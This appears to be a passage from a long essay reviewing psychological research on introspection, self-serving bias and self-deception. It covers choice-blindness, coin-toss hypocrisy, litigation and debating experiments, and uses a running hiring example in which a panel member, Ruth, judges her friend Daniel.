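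The rest may not have come from introspection. A woman might know from years of flat-hunting that she hates small rooms, and report that without having observed anything about her last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, but think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and so on. The second finding is weak evidence, since two women of the same age and background can have very different theories about themselves.

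The 100 choices took at least 11 minutes, so people were also remembering how they had chosen, although they may have observed this as they chose. For a listener, the accuracy of a report matters more than its source. Ruth's colleagues have seen her help appoint a few people at most. If choosing applicants is anything like choosing homes, she can tell them more about what she values in an applicant than they could work out by watching her.

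### What the homes and films leave out

Participants in the homes study saw all nine possible reasons 100 times, and the model tested only those nine for influence. A panel, by contrast, has no table showing everything that might sway Ruth. The homes result is compatible with the stockings result, because a shopper could know exactly how much she cares about sheerness and still have no idea that the stockings on the right had an advantage.

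Morris and colleagues also told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it. People rarely pay such attention in ordinary life, but the instruction may not have mattered much. In 1983, MacCoun had people rate imaginary characters, telling one third to pay careful attention and another third to think aloud. The reports from these two groups were no more accurate than those from people given no special instructions.

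People have little reason to be ashamed of wanting a big kitchen. But Morris and colleagues point out that when people choose between other people, they may be motivated not to know their own biases, or may know them and prefer not to admit it. Ruth's friendship with Daniel is that kind of influence, so the homes study doesn't show how well she could report it.

Some of the same researchers have tested less obvious influences. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (2025), Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues gave 727 people tasks that each produced one of 11 well-known biases, such as the anchoring effect, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Across the tasks, people's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its real influence at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many people were almost perfectly accurate.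 In Nisbett and Wilson's own anchoring study, by contrast, people reported the same moderate reliance on the anchor whether it had affected them greatly or not at all.

A correlation of 0.45 means the reports are somewhat accurate, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation in real influence unexplained. Even this much accuracy could be credited to introspection only if the reports were more accurate than those of observers.

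### Interviews and training

If people can report some of what moves them, they may be able to learn to report more. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tested an interview technique on 30 students by repeating the choice-blindness experiment with faces, including its three swaps per person. After two of the swaps, the experimenter handed the student the photograph and asked them to look at it carefully and explain their choice. After the other, the experimenter put the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

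The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment of choosing, picture the faces and describe what happened next. A typical question was, "When you are looking at her eyes, how do you do this?" The interviewer never asked "why", because Petitmengin and colleagues think this question invites justifications. Whenever the student drifted into generalities, the interviewer led them back to that one choice. Students described comparing the faces by laying one over the other in their minds, or imagining how a woman would react if they said hello.

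The students detected 20 of the 25 swaps that came with an interview (80%) and 16 of the 48 that did not (33%). These totals include swaps that students identified only at the end, some of them just after hearing about the trick, when people readily say they had noticed. Students objected immediately to eight of the 25 swaps with an interview (32%) and five of the 48 without one (10%), a threefold difference.

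It isn't clear that the interviewer's skill made the difference. Students in the interview condition spent a long time recalling the face they had chosen before they saw the wrong one, while the other students had the wrong face in front of them from the start. A student who wrote down everything she remembered, alone and with the photograph face down, might have done as well. Catching a swap also shows only that a student remembered which face she had picked, not that she really chose it by imagining how the woman would respond to a greeting.

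The interviewer also knew which photographs were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by saying that the questions never mentioned what was in the photograph, and that anyone can check the recordings. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes a stricter procedure, the "double blind interview", in which the interviewer hasn't seen what the subject saw and so can't hint at it. The subject briefly sees a display of many items, of which people can normally report only about four, and the interviewer tries to help them recover more.

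Adam Morris, who led the homes and films study, has proposed why such help might work. In a famous experiment, people concentrating on something else fail to notice a gorilla walking through the scene. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) suggests that people miss many of their own mental processes for the same reason, and could become aware of them by attending to them. Therapists and meditation teachers already assume something like this, but they find that becoming aware of these processes takes practice. That might be why a single instruction to pay attention made no difference in MacCoun's experiment.

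Morris describes the evidence as very limited. People who receive feedback on how well their confidence matches their accuracy get better at judging when they are right, and the improvement carries over from a visual task to a memory test. But judging whether an answer is right is different from knowing why you gave it. In other experiments, people encouraged to attend to their implicit attitudes (their quick positive or negative reactions to social groups) became able to predict their scores on a test of those attitudes.

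It is hard to distinguish people who have learned to observe themselves from people who have learned some psychology. For example, repeated exposure to something makes people like it more, though they usually deny that familiarity has anything to do with it. If people said after training that familiarity had influenced them, they might have noticed it, or the trainer might have given them the idea. Morris and colleagues suggest influencing choices in a way that would be difficult to predict, so that no theory would help, and then asking people what had changed. Until someone does that, suppose Ruth takes a course on bias in hiring and then tells the panel that her friendship with Daniel has probably inflated her opinion of him. She may well be right, but it will be hard to tell whether she noticed the bias in herself or got the idea from the course.

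## Experiments in which self-interest shapes judgement

A shopper loses little by learning that she prefers whatever lies on the right. It would be worse to learn that she avoids disabled people, or that she calls an offer fair because it pays her well. Researchers can detect such motives by comparing randomly assigned groups, but it is harder to find out whether people are aware of them. The two main methods for doing so are paying people for accurate answers and observing what they do when they think nobody is watching.

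### Respectable reasons for suspect choices

In *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), the psychologist Melvin Snyder and three colleagues asked people to choose which of two televisions to watch a film on. A stranger sat in front of each, and one of the strangers appeared to be disabled. When both televisions showed the same film, a little over half of the participants sat beside the disabled person. When the films were different, only about one in six did. The researchers varied which film went with which seat, so the films' quality can't explain the difference.

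When the films were the same, a participant who took the other seat had no obvious reason except to avoid the person in the first one. When the films differed, she could give a better reason, that she preferred the other film. She might have been telling the truth, since about half of participants would have chosen that film anyway.

It is easier to find a respectable reason for choosing a job applicant than for choosing a film, because applicants differ in many ways and nobody can say exactly how much each difference should count. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants favoured candidates partly by gender or race, and justified this by inflating the value of whatever qualifications the preferred candidate had. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people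 to consider a man or a woman for police chief. Participants decided that the job required the strengths the man happened to have, rather than describing him as better qualified. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

Ruth could do the same while reading every reference letter accurately. She can say that references matter most if Daniel has the best ones, and that experience matters most if Priya does. Either argument would sound reasonable to a panel that heard only that one.

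These experiments show that people bend their reasons towards a preference, but not whether they notice. Norton and colleagues think that people who do this appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others, and they may be right. But a participant who knew that she wanted a man for the job would also have talked up his strengths. Committing to the criteria early would have stopped her too, because she could no longer adjust them to fit him. A panel can ask Ruth to rank the criteria before she sees the names, which should help whether she is fooling herself or her colleagues.

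### A coin toss that nobody sees

Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to separate wanting to be fair from wanting to look fair. They told each participant to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger who would never know who had decided. One task was easy and came with a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, and the other was dull and had no reward. *In a Very Different Voice* reports that 16 of 20 people took the good task, though only one of them said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In the next study, the researchers suggested tossing a coin and left people alone to do it. Ten of the 20 did, and nine of those ten ended up with the good task. With a fair coin, nine or more out of ten would get the good task only about 1% of the time.

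Larger studies have found the same pattern, though less extreme. Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, offered people online a choice between five and 20 minutes of arithmetic, with an anonymous partner to do the other task. In their third study, 321 of 607 people took the short task, 44 took the long one, and 242 chose to toss their own coin. Of those 242, 168 reported that they would do the short task.

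A fair coin would have given the short task to about 121 of them. Nobody gains by lying to get the long task, so suppose that the 74 who took it were all honest. The rest of the table follows:

| | Coin gave them the short task | Coin gave them the long task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the short task | 121 | 47 | 168 |
| Took the long task | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Total | 121 | 121 | 242 |

About 47 people lied about the toss or never made it. The coins might have assigned the short task slightly more or less often than expected, but the number almost certainly lies between about 30 and 60. For any one of the 168, the best estimate of the chance that she lied is 28% (47 out of 168), because her report is the same as that of the 121 people who won honestly.

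About 39% of the people who lost the toss (47 of 121) took the short task anyway. Since the coin picked the losers at random, about 39% of the winners, another 47 people, would presumably have done the same if they had lost. These winners told the truth, but only because it suited them. Similarly, even if everything Ruth says is accurate, a listener cannot tell from that alone whether she would support Daniel with nothing to gain.

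Dong and colleagues also made some participants feel morally superior, for example by giving them false feedback on a personality test. These participants were less likely to take the short task outright, but no less likely to cheat after choosing to flip the coin.

### Whether the cheats fool themselves

A person who loses a coin toss and takes the good task anyway might know that she cheated. But *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) considers two ways she might deceive herself. She could misperceive what she did, for example by not looking closely at the coin or by deciding afterwards which side stood for which task. Or she could avoid comparing what she did with her own standard of fairness.

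People who took the good task rated their choice as more moral if they had tossed a coin first. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that those who took it after a toss rated the morality of their choice at 7.1 out of 9 on average, while those who took it without tossing gave themselves 3.6. Some of the first group had won the toss fairly, so the researchers labelled each side of the coin with the name of the person who would get the good task, so that nobody could misread the result, and secretly watched what people did. Those who tossed the coin and ignored the result still gave themselves 5.6, compared with 3.9 for those who did not toss it.

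The labels made no difference to how often people cheated, so misreading the coin does not explain the cheating. To test the second possibility, the researchers hung a mirror on the wall, because earlier studies had found that people cheat less when they are made more aware of themselves. With the mirror there, the suspicious excess of winning tosses disappeared. Batson and colleagues concluded that people who cheated without the mirror had avoided comparing their behaviour with their standards. But the mirror might also just have made people feel watched, which may well stop someone who cheats knowingly. The groups were also small.

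The ratings have a similar weakness, because participants gave them to an experimenter who they assumed had not seen the toss. Someone willing to lie about the toss could also lie about how moral she feels. A score of 5.6, close to the middle of the scale, could come from a person who half believes she was fair or from one who knows she wasn't but wants to appear decent.

Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, found a better way to tell self-deception from deceiving others. In one of their three studies, which had 256 participants altogether, people could let a coin decide how to divide some money between themselves and another person. They were willing to do so only if they could fudge the result. Someone who sincerely believed she was leaving the matter to chance would have had no reason to avoid a coin she couldn't fudge. This is evidence that many of the cheats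 knew before the toss what they would do if they lost. If so, they were deceiving the experimenter rather than themselves.

Sie doubts that taking the good task was wrong. In one of her examples, you are helping someone pick up spilled groceries when you spot an expensive-looking bracelet. You don't owe an equal chance at it to a second helper who arrives a moment later. The participant had likewise got there first, and the idea that a coin toss was fairest came from the researchers. Someone who gave herself a low rating might have meant only that she could have been more generous. This is a good objection to calling the people who simply took the good task hypocrites, but it doesn't excuse those who tossed the coin, lost, and reported a win.

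People can also protect their interests without saying or believing anything false. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other participants knew that they would get $6 or $5, but not which choice was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half didn't click it, and when the $5 choice was in fact better for the stranger, fewer than four in ten chose it.

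A person who takes the $6 without clicking can truthfully say that she didn't know it would hurt anyone. She has not deceived herself about the stranger's payoff, because she believes only that it could go either way. But she has avoided evidence that might trouble her. Similarly, Ruth might honestly report that Daniel had the best letters she read, when she had found no time to read Priya's last one.

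### Random roles in a lawsuit

The coin experiments test whether people lie about an event. To test whether self-interest changes what people *believe*, researchers randomly assign them a side in a dispute and ask them factual questions about it. Without random assignment, people might have taken a side because of beliefs they already held. For example, a person who thinks that companies owe their workers more is more likely to join a union.

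The two sides in a dispute can usually appeal to different, reasonable principles of fairness. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment in which Messick and Sentis told people that someone had earned $25 for seven hours of work and asked what someone who had worked ten hours should get. People who imagined that they had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, almost exactly the same hourly rate. Those who imagined that the other person had worked the ten hours said $30.29. Paying by the hour and paying people equally are both defensible, and participants leaned towards whichever favoured them.

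Babcock, Loewenstein and others tested this with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, with one person playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew they had the same pages and that a judge had already ruled on the case. They had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement and lost money for every five minutes they failed to agree. If they never agreed, the judge's award would apply. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the award, with a small bonus for a guess close to the true figure of $30,560. Over a series of these experiments, the motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice as high as the drivers'. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the less likely they were to settle.

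That last correlation might mean only that stubborn people both guess selfishly and bargain badly. To test this, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) varied when people learned their roles. According to lecture notes by the economist David Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), one group learned their roles before reading the case, and the other learned them after reading it and making their guesses. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $25,000 larger in the group that knew their roles from the start, and that group settled less often.

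Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. The results went in the same direction, but knowing the role affected settlement much less, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the conclusion that it had no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless count the replication as a success. The bias in the guesses replicated more strongly. It was a little under half as large as in the original study, but still a moderate effect by the standards of psychology.

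Since the second group made their guesses before they had a side, the comparison shows that having a side changed the guesses, but not how. A motorcyclist might have read the testimony more favourably to their own side, or read it fairly and then guessed high. An experiment on financial advice by Uri Gneezy and others comes closer to settling this. All 900 participants learned that they would earn a commission for recommending one of two investments, some before they had looked at the investments and some only afterwards. Those who learned first were 34 percentage points more likely to believe that the client would prefer the investment that paid the commission. An adviser who was lying for money would have lied either way. The commission seems to have had more influence while people were still weighing the evidence, as Daniel's friendship does when Ruth reads the word "independent". However,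 the experiment did not pay the advisers to report their beliefs accurately.

### Looking for the weaknesses in your own case

If people interpret a case in their own side's favour, making them consider the other side's arguments should reduce the bias. Babcock and colleagues gave the lawsuit to 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades. Half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award.

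| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

This is a large effect for a few minutes of writing. It also suggests that the biased guesses were sincere. If the students had known all along what the judge would probably say and were only bluffing, they would have learned nothing new from listing weaknesses. A better explanation is that they had overlooked or discounted those weaknesses until they were asked to list them.

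Part of the effect may have come from the instructions, though. The researchers told motorcyclists that the award was often lower than plaintiffs expected, and drivers that it was often higher than defendants expected, so a student could have moved her guess in the right direction without thinking about the case. But in another experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect on their guesses or on whether they settled. They expected their opponent to be biased and thought that they themselves were immune. So the list probably did matter. The second experiment also suggests that telling Ruth about favouritism in hiring will help the panel less than asking her to name three things wrong with Daniel.

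### Debaters and the side they drew

The lawsuit players were students in an unfamiliar role, and most of the studies were small. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion. Debaters know that the draw is no evidence of which side is right. They hear the motion, learn their side, and get 15 minutes to prepare. The surveys covered 19 motions and took place just before the debaters spoke and again after the debate.

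One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country, which would help those arguing for the motion. At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions or their side, those who would later argue for and against gave the same answers to questions like this one. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side thought the facts that suited it were more likely than the other did, with a gap of 7 percentage points. Debaters also estimated how likely it was that teams on their side would win in most of the other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference. The gap there was 6 points.

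An hour of listening to the other side did not close these gaps. The gap in factual beliefs fell to 5 points, the gap in confidence rose to 8, and neither change was clearly more than chance. The debaters had been listening, because afterwards they could list more arguments for the other side than before. About 80% of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day.

The gaps before the debate were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the same size as the effect of essay-writing in the 2024 dissonance replication. Earlier laboratory studies of people with something to argue for found effects that were, on average, about five times as large as those in the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers picked topics on which people were easy to sway, or that journals mostly published the striking results. The effect in the debates varied a lot between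 motions. On a motion supporting private military companies in the fight against terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was three times the average. A third measure, how much money debaters gave to a charity that favoured their side, showed little effect before the debate.

Debaters with more years of practice shifted about half as much on the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much in their confidence. The adjudicators, who are mostly experienced debaters, predicted the shift and slightly overestimated it. People can apparently know about this effect and still be subject to it, like the litigants who expected bias only in their opponents.

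### What payment for accuracy can show

A debater has some reason to tell a researcher that her side is right. She may want to seem committed, or to be consistent with the speech she is about to give. To counter this, Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy. Each answer gave the debater a chance of winning a cash prize, calculated as

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the probability she reported, in per cent, and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, people maximise their chance of winning by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose a debater thinks that a statement is 50% likely. If she reports 50, her chance of winning is 75% either way. If she reports 57 to flatter her side, her chance is 81.5% if the statement is true and 67.5% if it is false, which averages 74.5%.

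So on a €50 prize, exaggerating by 7 points would cost her about 25 cents on average, and on a €5 prize less than 3 cents. She also knew that the researchers would pay out on only one or two of her answers. Under this rule only large exaggerations lose much money, and the shifts in question were small. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate the actual cost by comparing debaters with the adjudicators, who answered the same questions without a side to argue. On the €50 questions the debaters gave up about €2 each. This is more than the simple calculation would give, perhaps because some debaters moved much further than others.

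The researchers randomly chose which questions carried a prize of €50 rather than €5. The gap between the two sides in factual beliefs was 7.5 points at €5 and 8.1 points at €50. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, though this difference could be due to chance. The result for factual beliefs is also imprecise, and the true effect of the larger prize might have been to reduce that gap by several points. If debaters were exaggerating on purpose, they were most likely doing so about their confidence.

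Still, deliberate exaggeration does not explain the factual answers very well. The answers had no bearing on who won the debate. Only about 19% of debaters made a guess that resembled the researchers' main hypotheses, and leaving them out did not shrink the effect. Most of the debaters were probably sincere in the basic sense that they believed what they wrote down, though they would have believed something slightly different if they had drawn the other side.

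It is less clear that the debaters were deceiving themselves. In their 15 minutes, they came up with on average almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, because that was their job. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. A debater who forgets that she looked mainly for arguments on her own side may simply have made a mistake, or she may have failed to allow for it because she preferred to believe in her case. Nobody has shown which explanation is right, and she would be equally sure of herself either way.

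In the coin experiments, a person who takes the good task after losing the toss usually seems to know that she lost. Debaters, litigants and employers have many considerations to weigh and no obvious point at which they go wrong. Ruth's opinion of Daniel is more like theirs. Her colleagues should worry that she might lie if she had to report a coin toss that decided between him and Priya, but when she is weighing references, they should worry more that she sincerely believes a biased judgement.

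### Believing your own case makes it more convincing

Debaters and litigants benefit from believing their own side if it helps them win. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and Self-Persuasion* (2020) summarises an experiment in which Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 688 people an intelligence test, then told some of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became about 6 percentage points more confident about their results, even though they were betting money on their own performance and so had a reason to be accurate.

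The researchers also changed people's confidence during the experiment. Those whose confidence rose became more persuasive, both verbally and nonverbally. Because the researchers caused the difference in confidence, better speaking ability or higher scores can't explain the result. This is the clearest evidence that a self-serving belief can benefit the person who holds it, and it fits the theory that people evolved to deceive themselves in order to deceive others.

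The debating competitions offer weaker support. Adjudicators gave slightly higher marks to debaters who happened to draw a side that agreed with the factual beliefs they had reported before the tournament. The draw was random, so talent can't explain the difference. But it could be due to luck, because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Schwardmann and colleagues call the evidence only indicative. They also point out that it doesn't show why people come to believe their own side. A belief could help a debater win even if it were only a side effect of spending 15 minutes thinking up arguments for it.

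## Theories of how people explain themselves

Any theory of self-explanation has to account for both the shoppers who denied that an item's position had influenced their choice and the people who could say quite precisely how much they cared about a kitchen. The main theories differ over what people consult when asked why they did something. Some theorists doubt that people answering this question are mainly trying to report a cause.

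### Inferring attitudes from behaviour

Daryl Bem, whose experiment on forgotten opinions was described earlier, proposed *self-perception theory* in 1967. According to the theory, people whose inner cues are weak or ambiguous work out what they think as an outsider would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. For example, a woman asked whether her husband likes brown bread may say that he must, because he is always eating it. Bem thought the husband might answer in much the same way.

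Daryl Bem's best argument that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior came from an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next volunteer that a dull task was fun. The students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. Festinger thought lying for so little made them uncomfortable, and that they eased the discomfort by deciding they had liked the task. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked how much a student in it had liked the task. They guessed the same pattern, though they had no discomfort to relieve. They could have reasoned that a student who praised the task for $20 probably did it for the money, but one who praised it for $1 may have meant it.

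The match does not show that the students reasoned as the outsiders did, since two people can reach the same answer by different reasoning. Some of the evidence that is hard to explain with Festinger's theory is also hard to explain with Bem's. An outsider would learn little about a student's opinions from an essay she had been ordered to write, so if Bem is right, students reminded that they could refuse should also have changed their opinions more. In the 2024 replication they did not. And if people infer their feelings from their actions, the volunteers who went closer to the boa constrictor should have described themselves as less afraid, but they did not.

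A recent experiment gives the theory better support. In *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?* (Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues, 2025), 40 people pressed a key in time with a flashing square. After every fifth flash, a green or red circle supposedly showed how well they were doing, but the colours were random. Participants occasionally had to report whether their mind had just been wandering. The odds that they said yes were about 46% higher after a red circle than after a green one, or roughly 55% of the time instead of 45% for a typical participant. Only two of the 40 thought the colours were random. A red circle might really have distracted people, so in a second experiment, with 111 people, the researchers secretly delayed some of the squares to make participants think they had mistimed their response. These participants also reported more mind-wandering.

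So people partly infer even whether they were paying attention a moment ago. But the circles shifted the answers only a little, and people also reported more mind-wandering when their timing really had been erratic. They may have noticed their minds drifting, or they may have noticed their erratic timing and inferred that their minds had drifted, as Bem would expect.

Morris and colleagues found that people explained their own choices better than observers who had clicked through the same 100 choices. For homes, the choosers' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. If people had only their outward behaviour to go on, the observers should have done equally well. Bem could answer that people's inner cues about homes and films are strong, but that reply is fair only if there is some way to tell,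 before asking people, when their cues are weak. The brain signals that Rebouillat and colleagues measured come close to providing one, since those signals were mostly weak when people fell for false feedback.

### Interpreting oneself like another person

In Carruthers's theory, people have more evidence about themselves than in Bem's. He thinks they understand themselves with the faculty they use to understand others, often called mindreading, but apply it to their inner speech and mental images as well as their behaviour. He also thinks they know some things directly, without interpretation, such as what they see and hear and what they currently feel like having. Ruth can feel pleased at the sight of Daniel's name without interpreting anything. But to know that she *judges* him the strongest candidate, she has to interpret the evidence, including what she says to herself about him.

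The choosers' advantage over observers doesn't refute Carruthers's view that people know their own minds by interpretation. A woman comparing two homes may hear herself think "too small", but an observer who later clicks through her choices will not. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* explains that people can know their own minds by interpretation and still know them better than others do, because the relevant evidence may be much easier to get in one's own case. Carruthers adds that having more evidence does not guarantee a more reliable conclusion.

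Carruthers's theory is safer than Bem's, but also harder to test by scoring people's accuracy. It makes a riskier prediction about disorders. If people use a single faculty to understand others and to know their own attitudes, no disorder should impair one ability and leave the other intact. Some researchers have claimed that autism impairs only the first and schizophrenia only the second. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, disputes both claims. He also disputes reports of "unsymbolized thinking", in which people say they knew exactly what they were thinking although no words or images were present. Such thoughts would be a serious problem for his theory because they would leave nothing to interpret. But the evidence for them consists of people's reports about their own minds, and the reliability of such reports is what the theory questions.

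A simpler account of how people know what they believe is that they consider the question itself, without examining their minds. To find out whether she believes that whales are mammals, a person can ask herself whether whales are mammals and, if she answers yes, conclude that she believes it. The reviewer admits that this inference looks mad, because a fact about whales is no evidence about anybody's beliefs. Yet it can give her knowledge of her belief even if she is wrong about whales, because she would not start from the claim unless she believed it.

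Carruthers objects that her answer must be either a sentence in her head or a silent judgement. If it is a sentence, she has to interpret it like any other. If it is a silent judgement, something in her mind has to detect it, and this would be the inner observation that the simple account was meant to avoid. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a good answer to the second objection. People reason from their beliefs all the time without first detecting that they have them, and Carruthers himself does not think ordinary reasoning needs an inner observer.

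However, this method works only for finding out *what* a person believes, not why. Ruth can ask herself whether Daniel is the strongest candidate and learn that she thinks so. But she can't learn whether the letters or the friendship convinced her by asking a similar question about Daniel. For that, she needs either evidence about the causes of her opinion or some way of observing them.

### Whether there is anything to find

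The psychologist Nick Chater thinks that people have no stable store of beliefs and motives to examine. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he argues that the mind improvises them when someone asks. He relies heavily on the choice-blindness experiments, in which people were handed a photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Some praised the woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none. He also draws on Gazzaniga's idea of an interpreter, a system in the brain that produces explanations for a person's own behavior.

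The earrings case shows that a person can invent a reason on the spot, but not that she had no preference before. A preference for one face over another may be weak enough for a confident experimenter to override, while a preference for large homes is not. Morris and colleagues assumed in their models that each person used the same weights for all 100 choices, and their checks found no strong violation of this. People who were improvising would be unlikely to choose so consistently, and even less likely to describe their choices accurately afterwards. Chater could say that they made up a policy in the first few rounds and then stuck to it. That would explain the data, but even a made-up policy is a motive in the ordinary sense if the person follows it and can report it.

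### Some processes open, others closed

A more moderate view is that people can observe some of what goes on in their minds if they attend to it and remember it. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment rules out the stronger view that people have full access to their mental processes. Timothy Wilson later took a more pessimistic view, writing that people have no direct access to most of their mental processes "no matter how hard we try".

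Morris thinks Wilson confuses mental processes that people fail to notice with those they cannot notice. His example is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of cases. Someone asked how many homicides there are might recall a few, notice that they came easily, and settle on a high number. She could observe herself taking each of these steps, but not how her memory found the cases, however hard she tried. On this view, whether people can notice an influence on their judgment depends on whether it works through steps like these or through underlying processes such as memory retrieval.

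*How does explicit reliability guide choices?* reports a case of the first kind. People made choices with the help of sources labeled with their reliability. Sources that were right only half the time carried no information, but they still swayed people. Participants said that these sources had influenced them, and reported more influence when more of these sources agreed with their choice. The sources were in plain view, though, so an observer might have made the same estimate by counting the ones that agreed.

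The moderate view fits the mix of successes and failures better than the others do, partly because it can explain almost any result by inferring from a person's report whether she was attending to the influence. A training experiment that ruled out good guessing would test the view properly. For now, Morris relies partly on evidence from therapy. Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, found that patients were barely aware of certain recurring thoughts until he told them to watch for them. But patients told to look for gloomy thoughts may also start having them, or start describing old thoughts as gloomy.

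The failures may also have different causes. Morris accepts that people might notice a process and immediately forget it, or notice it only dimly. If Ruth briefly registered her pleasure at Daniel's name and then forgot it, a colleague who asked her straight after the interview might learn something. If the friendship instead made his answers sound cleverer to her, the cleverness of his answers may have been all she could notice.

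### Self-deception as a means of persuasion

Inattention alone doesn't explain why people's mistakes about their own motives favour themselves. In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that if animals gain by deceiving each other, natural selection will favour those that detect deception. That in turn will favour animals that hide some of their motives from themselves, so that they don't reveal the deception.

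von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed this into a general theory of human self-deception. A liar has to keep the truth in mind and suppress it while telling a consistent story, and the strain may show. Someone who believes her own story has no such strain. She may also face less anger if she turns out to be wrong, since people forgive a mistake more readily than a lie.

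Several findings offer some support for the theory. The strongest is still Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment with the intelligence test, in which extra confidence made people more persuasive. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. But the confidence may not have caused these misjudgments. A student might both overrate himself and impress his classmates because he talks a lot. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reports that people found self-deception less effortful than deceiving others, as the theory predicts, but it measured effort by asking them.

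Critics dispute the theory's premise that people are good at detecting lies. According to *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), research contradicts it. If listeners seldom catch liars, a liar gains little from believing her own lies, and doing so makes her lose track of the truth. The theory's defenders can reply that strangers in a laboratory are a poor model for a small group whose members know each other for life. That is plausible, but it makes the best available data less relevant to the theory.

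Another difficulty is that listeners evolve too. *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) points out that if believing one's own exaggerations made people more persuasive, natural selection should have favoured listeners who discount confidence. The advantage of self-deception might then shrink or disappear. It could last if confident people are usually right, because listeners who ignored confidence would lose more than they gained.

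Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may have evolved because it benefits the individual directly, not because it helps fool others. For example, a person who overrates her chances may try harder. But if she instead decided that long odds were worth taking, she could try harder and still know when to give up. A false belief is therefore a clumsy way to produce effort. It is a less clumsy way to impress others, so Trivers's version answers this objection better.

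McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, suggest that a person's audience may be herself. She can treat her own words and actions as signs of what kind of person she is, and speak or act in certain ways to reassure herself. This is close to Bem's theory with a motive added. It would explain why some people repeat a claim almost ritually without quite believing it. For example, Ruth might tell her husband every evening that she is being completely fair about Daniel, even though her husband has no say in the appointment.

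### Why nobody has to hide the motive

In all these explanations, self-deception serves a purpose. But ordinary reasoning can produce both a biased belief and honest ignorance of the bias, without any process meant to conceal it. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* cites research in which people interpret ambiguous information as confirming their existing beliefs, which are mostly flattering.

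Suppose that Daniel's and Priya's letters each contain ten ambiguous remarks, and that each time Ruth reads a remark, it has an even chance of striking her as favourable. She reads Priya's letters once and counts about five favourable remarks. When a remark about Daniel strikes her as unfavourable, she thinks she must have misunderstood it, because she knows him, so she reads it again and accepts her second impression. About half of the five unfavourable remarks now seem favourable, so Daniel ends up with seven or eight out of ten.

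Ruth has been honest at every step. If a colleague asked whether she had read the letters carefully, she could truthfully say that she had read Daniel's twice. Her interest in his success affected only when she stopped checking, and she doesn't remember deciding to stop, because she did so when everything seemed clear. Nothing has pushed the motive out of her awareness. If she reread Priya's unfavourable remarks too, both candidates would finish with seven or eight.

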